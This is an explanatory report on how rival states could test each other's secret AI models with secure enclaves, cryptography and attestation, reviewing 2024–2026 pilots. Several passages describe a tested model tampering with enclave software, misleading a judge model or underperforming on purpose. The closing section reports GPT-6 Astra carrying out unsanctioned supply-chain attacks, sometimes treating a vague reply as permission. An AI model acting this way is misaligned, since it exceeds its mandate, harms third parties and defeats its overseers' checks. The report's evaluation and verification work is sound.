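Enclaves are meant to protect cloud customers from the company renting them a computer. Without an enclave, the company could read a customer's data in the computer's memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models have a similar key. NVIDIA burns one into every H100, the GPU used in the Gemini pilot. If these secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, no one can trust the later steps.

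Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so an operator who pulls out the memory modules or the disk gets only encrypted data. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between its H100 GPU and the main processor, but not the memory inside the GPU's package. It considers that memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools", but intelligence services have better tools.

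Encrypting the memory does not show which software is running, so each layer of software measures the next before starting it. The measurement is a hash, a short value that changes if anything in that software changes. The chain runs from the firmware through the core of the operating system to the application that runs the test. These layers make up the trusted computing base, all the software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in any layer can defeat the protection, so engineers keep the layers small and remove features such as remote login.

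The chip then signs the measurements with its private key to produce the attestation report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form as

σ = Sign(private key; Hash(code), nonce).

The nonce is a random number that the user picks for this one request, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The enclave also puts a new public key in the report. The user encrypts its data with that key, and only the enclave described in the report can decrypt it.

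A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. With a reproducible build, the developers publish the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, bit for bit. The asking state's engineers can then read the code, build it themselves and check that its hash matches the one in the report. A state without the engineers can rely on someone else's rebuild, and a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. The chip's own lowest-level code is usually secret, so users have to trust its manufacturer for that part, but every customer gets the same code, so an operator cannot alter it to target one of them.

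The user sends its data only after confirming that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the report contains the user's own nonce and that every hash matches the expected one. An operator can then cheat only with the manufacturer's help, which is less reassuring when the manufacturer is based in one of two rival states.

The Gemini pilot did not fully meet this standard. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not reproduce its builds, because the build process used private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators could accept that, but a rival state would want its own way to check.

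### From one user to two

An enclave protects its users from the machine's operator but not from each other. If the program inside prints one user's data on the other's screen, the chip will still encrypt the memory and sign the report. The two users therefore need a program that both have checked, that handles their inputs as agreed, and that neither can change afterwards.

The classic example is the Millionaires' Problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. One of them starts an enclave that runs a short open-source program. The program takes a number from each of them, reports who has more, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Both millionaires request an attestation report, check it against their own build of the program and only then send their balances. The one who started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

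Suppose Alice has $40 million and Bob has $55 million. The program announces Bob's name, so Alice learns that he has more than $40 million and Bob learns that she has less than $55 million. If the program allowed more rounds, Alice could enter made-up balances and halve the possible range of Bob's balance each time. Twenty rounds would reveal any balance up to $1 billion to within about $1,000, so the agreed program has to limit the number of rounds. Alice could also lie undetected in the first round, because attestation shows which program processed the inputs but not whether the inputs were true.

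A model test is harder because the secrets include code. The answering state's software for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the asking state's scoring code may reveal what it is looking for. Neither state will approve a program it cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include basic steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. Software in the enclave would check the hidden code against the list and attest to the result, so each side would know, without reading the other's hidden code, that it cannot send data out.

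The pilot did not fully achieve this either. Some of the code went unchecked because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI, the auditing institute that ran the evaluation with the benchmark's owner, knew and accepted this.

Secrecy is harder to keep in a cyber test, because the model has to send commands to a test network, called a range. If the range ran on the asking state's machines, that state would see every command and so learn the answering state's methods. The range therefore has to run inside the protected environment with the model, and only the "yes" or "no" should come out. Duddu and He warn that a model inside an enclave can still leak secret inputs through what it writes, so releasing a full transcript would be risky for both states.

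The model is also a skilled attacker, and it runs inside the enclave, close to the software that guards both secrets. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that if a model tampered with its test software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. That would need extra safeguards, because the measurements the paper describes record each layer as it loads, so they would not show later changes. A sensible design would put the model and the range in separate enclaves with a narrow, checked connection between them.

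### How much an enclave slows a model down

*Double Blind Evals* puts the overhead of a GPU enclave at less than 5% and cites a 2023 post by NVIDIA. The post doesn't give that figure. It says only that protected work runs at close to normal speed when there is a lot of computation for each byte of input. Phala, a confidential computing company, did find an overhead below 5% for most typical queries on an H100, in *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024).

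The following month, a revised version of *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) raised the figure to 7%. The study covers three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each run on a single GPU. The smallest model lost 6.9% of its speed on an H100 and 8.8% on the newer H200, while the largest lost almost nothing on the H100. The result for the largest model may understate how much the enclave slows it down. Even without protection, that model ran about 28 times slower than one with 14 billion parameters, and such a slow setup could hide a small delay.

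An independent test on the machine type used in the Gemini pilot found a larger slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports speed gaps of 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion, measured as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

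Differences in software explain much of the spread. GPUs calculate at full speed in confidential mode, but encryption delays the data and commands sent to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each command took about 12 microseconds longer to send. One common program sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. On another program, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34–39% of its speed with standard settings. Software that bundled the commands and copied data in the background cut the loss for a larger model to around 1%.

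Asad and Grunseid also tested models spread over several GPUs, where the links between GPUs need encryption too. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss rose to 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but NVIDIA's results are in the same range. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0–7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters on its newer B300 hardware.

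These costs would hardly matter to the two states. At the $85 per attempt that AISI estimated, a 20% surcharge would add $170 to a ten-attempt test. *Double Blind Evals* says that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. It also predicts that frontier models with trillions of parameters will need many connected servers. Asad and Grunseid measured only one server and expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect.

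### Cryptography instead of a trusted chip

Two states that cannot agree on a chip to trust could turn to mathematics. In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its secrets into random-looking shares. To share the number 7 between two computers, for example, one gets 23 and the other gets −16. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that a single share reveals nothing.) The computers can add two shared numbers by adding their own shares, without talking to each other. Multiplication is harder because

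(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂,

and the two middle terms combine shares that sit on different computers. The computers have to exchange masked messages to calculate them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it writes.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, reports that cryptographic methods offer the strongest guarantees of the methods it covers, but that most tests use small models. The first cryptographic system to run a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes per token, and it assumed that all three of its computers followed the protocol. Network communication causes only part of the delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured slowdowns of 50 to 200 times on small image and number-processing models with no communication between computers.

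At five minutes per token, the cyber test is infeasible. Even if the model wrote only one million of the 100 million tokens in its budget and reading the rest took no time, a single attempt would take nine and a half years.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The asking state would encrypt its tasks, the answering state would run its model on the encrypted text, and only the asking state could decrypt the result. The weights would never leave the answering state's servers. Each multiplication reduces the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation, and the computer regularly has to restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping. It also has to approximate functions that are not made of additions and multiplications.

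This method is improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one H100. An older design took 1,652 seconds on the same task. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. If the time per token is the same for longer texts, reading 100 million tokens on eight H100s would still take about 230 days, and this is a small model by current standards.

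Those timings cover only reading. Writing usually requires the user to decrypt each new token, encrypt it again and send it back. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) removed that exchange, so the user can send a prompt and stay offline until the full answer is ready. The system took 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards.

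Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption lets the asking state decrypt whatever the model writes, so in a cyber test it would get a full record of the rival's attack methods. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol, so their system gives the user no proof of which model produced the answer. A separate zero-knowledge proof could provide this, but it would require more computation.

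Cryptography is already practical for smaller computations, though. If the asking state wants to know only whether the rival's model is better than its own, the last step is to compare two scores, which is the Millionaires' Problem again. The states could run the model in an enclave that splits the rival's score into two shares, one for each state, and then compare the scores with multi-party computation. The asking state's own score would never enter the enclave, where a flaw in the chip might expose it.

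## Carrying out a double-blind evaluation: steps and pilots

A secure enclave is the only one of the arrangements for running the cyber test that protects both sides' secrets and runs a large model at a useful speed. The two sides still have to get their secrets into the enclave, agree on every program that will use them, and get an answer out. *Double Blind Evals* is a joint report by Google, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and MLCommons, first released in August 2026. It describes a procedure in which OpenMined's PySyft software handles most of the exchange.

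### The procedure

1. The two sides agree to hold the test. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the tasks and the scoring code.
2. One side launches a GPU enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the value it expects.
4. The sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test, which have the same format as the real ones but contain nothing secret. Each side uses them to write and debug its own code.
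5. Each side uploads its real code and secret files through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. Each side reads the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code.
8. The enclave releases the result to one side or to both, as they chose when they submitted the code.
9. The enclave deletes whatever is left and shuts down.

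The two states can skip the mock versions if the model has a standard interface that takes in and returns text. A cyber test would probably need them. The asking state could supply a harmless practice network that accepts commands the same way the real range does, and the answering state could supply a public model. Without these mock versions, a trivial formatting error would first appear in the real run, where neither state could look inside to find it.

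In this order, the weights and the test are already in the enclave when the two sides start reviewing each other's code. In an earlier trial, in 2024, the sides approved the code first and transferred their files only when the run began. Rival states would probably prefer the 2024 order, because if they could not agree on the code, neither would have sent anything secret to the other's machine.

### Approving code that the other side has blacked out

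In step 6, each side can approve partly blacked-out code because even a secret program is made of small, ordinary operations. A language model's code multiplies tables of numbers, adds them and picks out large values. Anyone can read how these operations work in public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The owner's secret is which operations the program uses and in what order.

Suppose the answering state's program has four parts, which read a task, run the model's layers, turn the resulting numbers into text and pass the text on. The state blacks out the part that runs the layers and shows the other three in full. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list. A function that starts a network server, for example, cannot go on the list. If none of the functions in the hidden part can send data out of the enclave, or write it somewhere from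 which it would leave, the hidden part cannot do so either, however the owner has combined them. The asking state can hide its scoring code in the same way.

The guarantee depends on the list being right. A function that saves a table to disk looks harmless, but it is dangerous if another program later sends the file out. The list also restricts only where data can go, not what the hidden code computes. Hidden code made entirely of permitted additions and multiplications could still make the model perform badly whenever a task looked like a hacking test. Hidden scoring code creates a risk for the answering state, because it could encode information about the model in the score. A single "yes" or "no" could carry very little of this information, but a detailed score report could carry a lot.

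Nobody has yet shown the check working on a commercial model's entire code, and in the 2026 pilot it did not cover all of Gemini's code.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attempt by two organisations to carry out such a procedure together. OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so neither organisation put in a real secret. Each organisation kept its files on its own servers, and the enclave, an H100 with an AMD processor, ran in Microsoft's cloud.

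A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules on which inputs it could use, what it could output and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules, and a shared log recorded every action. The researcher could see GPT-2's entire design. This did not matter because the model was public, but Trask and colleagues listed hiding the design as future work.

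The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing what to run. The machine time is a poor guide to speed because both the model and the dataset were tiny. A real evaluation would probably take people much longer, because nobody on this call had anything to lose, and the recorded time doesn't seem to include the time each organisation spent getting internal permission to take part.

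Participants said the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. An earlier OpenMined project found a similar problem, described in *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by the designer who led the project. It draws on interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended, because people found its guarantees hard to interpret and were unsure how the agreed rules would be enforced. The designer responded with prototypes of a voting screen, where each party could block a computation, and a simplified view of the process for staff who don't read code.

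A padlock icon works for people who already trust whoever decides when to display it. A rival state would want to see the hashes themselves, and its engineers would presumably spend weeks examining them.

### The 2026 pilots

In 2026 both sides contributed real secrets. Google's was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was about a year old (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, July 2025). Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). It ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in an enclave on Google's own cloud. Google's software streamed the weights in at the start. The model then received its prompts over a channel between programs on the same machine, so sending the prompts needed no network connection.

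AVERI, a nonprofit, ran the first test. Its founder used to run policy research at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how often a model gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. The suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms, and few members of MLCommons' own working groups had seen them.

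The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The cyberattack prompts tested whether the model would help someone who asked for an attack, not whether it could carry one out. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, specialised AI models normally decide which answers break the benchmark's rules, but in the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them.

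MINT Research says AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, and *Double Blind Evals* doesn't give the number of prompts. Outsiders therefore know that the procedure was completed, but they can't tell how safe the model is. They also can't compare its answers inside and outside the enclave to see whether the unusual set-up changed its behaviour.

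Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said that AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test on the same model, using a private set of prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the model's answers in either test. The joint report gives no result for Singapore's test. The test is still the closest precedent for the hypothetical exchange, because a government body tested a foreign company's secret model. But Singapore and Google are on good terms, and Singapore could accept an enclave in which Google ran the cloud and signed the attestation. The American standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined to run evaluations through PySyft, and plans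 to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

The participants describe these as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model, a claim that depends on each of those qualifiers. The 2024 trial doesn't count because its model and data were public. The joint report acknowledges that MedPerf, MLCommons' medical platform, had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave, but those weren't frontier language models. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of a year-old budget model. It would be fairer to say that a leading AI company put the weights of a commercial language model into an enclave along with a test that the company could not read. Isaac and colleagues say this protection will matter most for cybersecurity and for testing by government bodies.

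### Auditing training data and proving an audit took place

Two smaller projects cover parts of the problem that the Gemini pilots didn't. In the first, which bears on the asking state's question about training data, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to let an outside evaluator search a private training dataset without seeing it. Most of the dataset's more than 200,000 documents were ordinary web pages, but AISI had supplied a private batch rich in information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

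The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data and sent it to EleutherAI, which reviewed the code and ran it on the real documents. The program used a standard method that ranks a document highly if it often uses a search term that is rare in other documents. For the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, it found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant. It did worse with the respiratory virus RSV, where it found 60% of the relevant documents and only 11% of those it flagged were relevant. For influenza, the figures were 57% and 21%.

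These rates are less of a problem if the evaluator only wants to know whether the dataset contains any such material. If it contains five relevant documents, and the search has a 60% chance of finding each one independently of the others, the search will miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). But the misses weren't random. Many were documents about commercial products and laboratory reagents, which suggests that the search was weak on particular kinds of text. A state hiding stolen plans of a power network could exploit such a weakness by changing the names in the plans.

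Someone also has to check the flagged documents for false alarms. In this project, staff at EleutherAI, which owned the data, inspected roughly 60 documents and released only a summary. If rival states used this arrangement, the answering state would decide whether the evidence against it was genuine. The asking state would also have to show the answering state its search terms, which would reveal what it suspected. Because the program ran on EleutherAI's machines, the evaluator had no proof that it had run as written or on the promised data. EleutherAI left that problem to future work.

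The second project addresses that kind of proof. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1 inside an enclave. It protects the model and the benchmark even if their owners don't trust each other, and it lets the model's users later verify that the model they are using complies. This verification could be useful to states. If the asking state received a "yes" and wanted help from its allies, they could check the signed result instead of relying on its word. Llama-3.1 is an open-weight model, though, so the prototype did not have to satisfy an owner who needed to keep the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues also concede that the approach still depends on the companies that make the hardware.

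### From prompts to a cyber range

Some of the asking state's questions are close to what the pilots did. A test of whether the model refuses stated requests has the same form as the AILuminate test. A set of separate hacking puzzles, each with one correct answer, would be the next closest. The 32-step attack is much further from the pilots, because the model has to send commands to a simulated network for hours and react to what comes back. None of the pilots included such a network, so the assessments in the table's last column are inferred from how the pilots worked.

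| | The 2026 pilots | The cyber test | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | One H100 | Many chips, probably on several servers | Engineering, apart from leaks through timing |
| Length of run | Single answers to prompts | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each | Engineering |
| Outside connection | Not needed to answer prompts | Not allowed, though real attackers have one | Engineering, with some loss of realism |
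| Contents of the test | Text | Running software, including deliberate flaws | Unsolved |
| What the model does | Writes answers | Attacks whatever it can reach | Unsolved |
| Grading | AVERI's staff read the answers | Neither state can read the transcript | Unsolved, except for simple pass marks |

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The weights alone would fill 13 H100s, so the model would need at least two of the usual eight-GPU servers. Clusters of this kind are the next milestone in the joint report. Encryption hides the content of the messages between GPUs, but not when the GPUs send them. Trask and colleagues warned that these timings could reveal proprietary information about a model, and that the problem needed study before anyone used large clusters.

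Long runs are more likely to fail partway through. Because an enclave's keys disappear when it stops, a power cut near the end of an attempt would lose all the progress. The software could save its progress in encrypted form and release the key only to a new enclave with the same hash. But whoever ran the machine could then restart an attempt from the same saved point several times, giving the model more chances than the states had agreed. To prevent this, the software would have to count restarts somewhere they could not reset the counter. This is fiddly, but it doesn't seem to need any new science.

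Cutting the outside connection is simple, but in a cyber test the model has to send commands to the range, and the rule for blacked-out code bans functions that use a network. The states would have to make an exception for one connection, from the model to the range. To partly make up for the lack of internet access, they could load common hacking tools and manuals into the enclave beforehand. A model that is good at finding help online would still do worse in this test than in a real attack, so a "no" would be slightly less reassuring.

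The contents of the range are a more serious obstacle. AVERI's prompts were text, which does nothing until a model reads it. A range consists of running programs, some with deliberate flaws, and the asking state wants to keep all of them secret. The answering state therefore can't approve the range by reading it. The list of permitted functions doesn't help either, since an operating system has to open connections and write files to work. The answering state would have to rely instead on keeping the range and the model in separate enclaves. This separation would be secure only if the small program that passes commands and replies between them had no exploitable flaws.

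If the model itself found a mistake in the enclave's software similar to the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, it could read the scoring code or change the answer. Engineers may be able to make the program between the two enclaves small enough to check line by line, but not the graphics drivers and operating systems around it.

Grading would also have to change, because a full transcript would give away both states' secrets. A program inside the enclave would have to decide the result instead. It can easily check whether the model took over the last machine, for example by hiding a random password there and checking whether the model reports it. Detecting that the model cheated or that the range was broken is much harder, so the program could mistake failures caused by a faulty range for those of a weak model.

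The asking state could guard against a faulty range by first running a public model on it in the same enclave and reading that transcript itself. Detecting cheating requires a judge that understands what the model did. One possibility is to have a judge model read the transcript inside the enclave, much as specialised models normally grade AILuminate. Both states would have to trust the judge, and the model under test could write text designed to mislead it.

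## Checking that the right model was tested at full strength

Suppose the enclave in the hypothetical exchange runs the ten attempts and releases a signed "no". The asking state wants to conclude that the rival's model cannot take over the simulated network in 3 of 10 tries. That conclusion also depends on four assumptions behind the answer.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could still be false |
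|---|---|---|
| The enclave ran the submitted weights | A commitment, which the enclave checks before it starts | Someone forges the attestation |
| The rival uses those weights | Training records, inspections, informants | The rival runs another model on hidden machines |
| The enclave ran the agreed test | A commitment and an attested program, or a zero-knowledge proof | The agreed program has a flaw |
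| The model did its best | Large budgets, good tools, training by the asking state | The model or its owner holds back |

Cryptography can come close to proving what ran on the machine. It is much less useful for verifying which model the rival uses and how well the model performed, so a state that wanted to mislead would focus on those claims.

### Fixing the weights and the test in advance

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a file that fixes its content without revealing it. To make one, the answering state takes its weights file *W*, picks a long random number *r*, and sends its rival only

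*c* = Hash(*r*, *W*).

Nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same *c*, so the answering state can't swap its model later. The rival also can't work out the weights from *c*. Without the random number, a rival that suspected the submitted model was a public one could hash every public model and look for a match. The asking state commits in the same way to a package containing its range, its scoring code and the rules on budgets and attempts.

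Weights files are large, so software usually builds the fingerprint in stages. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, splits into about a million blocks of one megabyte. The software hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains after 20 rounds. Checking one block against that final hash requires only 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, so when the model is spread over several servers, each server can check its own part.

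The test then runs as follows.

1. The two states exchange commitments.
2. Each uploads its real files and its random number to the enclave.
3. The agreed program recomputes both fingerprints and stops if either differs from the commitment.
4. It runs the ten attempts and writes a short record containing the two commitments, the answer and the date.
5. It signs the record with a private key that the enclave created for itself. The attestation report contains the matching public key and the program's hash.

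Anyone with the report and the record can follow the chain. The manufacturer's certificate authenticates the chip, the chip's signature identifies the program, and the program's signature links the answer to two particular files.

The answering state should commit to its model's fingerprint before the asking state sends out its test. If the test leaked after that, the answering state could still train a model on it, but the program would reject the new model because its fingerprint would be different.

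A commitment to a weak model is just as valid as a commitment to a strong one, so these checks don't show whether the answering state picked the right file. They also depend on the chip's private key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign a false report.

### Proving the result without trusting the chip

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that last dependence. A proof of inference (running a trained model to get an output) shows that a statement of this form is true: "I know a file *W* and a random number *r* that match the commitment *c*, and a model with weights *W* turns this input into this output." The proof does not reveal *W*.

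A simpler trick gives the flavour of how this can work. Suppose someone claims that two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give a third, *C*, and each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing the calculation the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *v* and test whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*,

which takes about 300 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply random checks of this sort to numbers that the prover has committed to, so the checker never sees the numbers themselves.

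The weights stay hidden, and the input and output can too if the prover commits to them. The proof usually reveals the model's design, because the checks depend on the number and size of its layers, but the answering state wants to hide the design as well. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so engineers have to round the model's calculations. The model in the proof can therefore differ slightly from the one the rival runs.

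A bigger difficulty for the two states is that the prover has to know everything that goes into the calculation. If the answering state made the proof, it would have to see the test, so the proof would have to come from inside the enclave, where both secrets already are. The proof would still be useful there, because a rival that had stolen the chip's key could forge an attestation but not a proof. The asking state could still believe the answer, but it couldn't be sure that its test had stayed secret.

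Speed is the main obstacle. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, a single attempt of 100 million tokens would need 50,000 proofs, or about 17 months of computing. Researchers have built faster provers since, but even one a hundred times faster would need five days per attempt, and frontier models are much larger than the one zkLLM was tested on.

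The enclave could instead commit to the full transcript, after which the asking state would pick 20 stretches at random and the enclave would prove only those. This would take five hours at zkLLM's speed. If a weaker model had secretly produced half of the transcript, the chance that all 20 picks missed that half would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Sampling works much better against a substituted model than against a doctored transcript, because 20 picks from 50,000 would almost always miss a single reply altered at the decisive moment.

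### Whether the rival uses the model it submitted

Everything so far concerns files inside a machine. The asking state needs evidence linking those files to the model that might attack its electricity companies.

The asking state may be able to check the tested model against one in public use. If the answering state's public service also runs in enclaves, the asking state can connect as an ordinary user, request an attestation and compare the fingerprint in it with the tested model's. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype built partly for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in an enclave during evaluation as during deployment or training. They expected minimal versions soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

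Checking that the tested version matches the final one is difficult even when the developer cooperates. OpenAI was cooperating with AISI, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch.

The other link is to a declared training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Software on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps records of the training run detailed enough to show how it arrived at those snapshots. Inspectors visit some of the chips, take the snapshots and check them against the records, for example by repeating a short stretch of the training to see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. They also track chips from the factory onwards, to make sure no one is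 training on chips they don't know about.

Later proposals look for ways to do this without trusting the chips' own software. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would sit on the cables between chips, copy the traffic and check it against the declared work. Power meters and other sensors would estimate the total computing a data centre had done, so inspectors could check whether the declared work accounts for it. Repeating a stretch of work exactly is difficult because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest runs may not match. Baker and colleagues discuss how to control that, and they list much of the rest as unsolved engineering problems.

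If such a system worked, the answering state could not easily pass off a small or outdated model as its flagship. A model is unlikely to be a decoy if it has a complete history, from random starting weights to final weights, and training it used most of a large data centre's computing output for several months.

The developer could still improve the model after the test, since a modest amount of extra training might go unnoticed. Even one training step completely changes the model's fingerprint, so a commitment can't be used to recognise a model that is nearly the same as the tested one.

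Military use would be harder still to notice. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one ordinary disk, and two servers can hold them in memory. An army attacking a foreign power network with the model could run it in a basement that no inspector knows about, and would never offer the other side an attestation. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring use by keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre. That can work against thieves, but here the state that owns the weights is the one that wants to take them out.

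The remaining ways to check are whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are. Copying a file to two military servers takes very few accomplices. The asking state should therefore rely on its spies to check whether the tested weights are the ones in military use, and treat the signed answer as a fact about the submitted model only.

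### How effort changes the score

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. It covers the time and tokens the model gets, the tools it can use, its instructions, and its scaffolding, which is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its commands.

Test results depend heavily on the model's computing budget. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on AISI's ranges, and AISI expected further gains with a larger budget. In a mid-2026 article on test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works), AISI reported that raising the caps changed how capable models looked, how hard the tasks they could solve were, and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing.

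The Zero Energy results show how much a time or token limit could matter. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures, unless the model had worked faster because it knew about the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 73.1 million tokens, so a budget of 70 million would also have cut off at least half of its successful runs. Two states could agree to either limit in good faith.

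Help Net Security notes that AISI thought larger budgets, better scaffolding or human guidance might have raised the models' scores. AISI also didn't measure how far the models could help a human attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's warning that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

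A model's failure on one test can easily mislead evaluators about how it will do on another. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's success rate on easy challenges against real, off-the-shelf software and hardware was 63%, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets. In December, the same model solved Zero Energy, a test on a hardened network. The two tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but the September result did not prove that hardened defences would hold against the model.

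### The same weights in two configurations

AI companies use several layers of protection against abuse of their models. OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that watch for abuse and can block it), and detection of abuse after it happens. The refusals are part of the model's weights, but the classifiers are outside them, and whoever runs the model can switch the classifiers off.

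Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions and carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. The institute's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes a fully simulated environment in which an AI auditor played the part of the outside world. Most scenarios began in the middle of a long task, with the sort of summary a model receives when its earlier work no longer fits in its memory, because such summaries had played a part in a real security incident at AISI. The testers used the highest reasoning setting and could read the model's full chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts.

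According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never carried out such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the attacks became occasional but did not stop.

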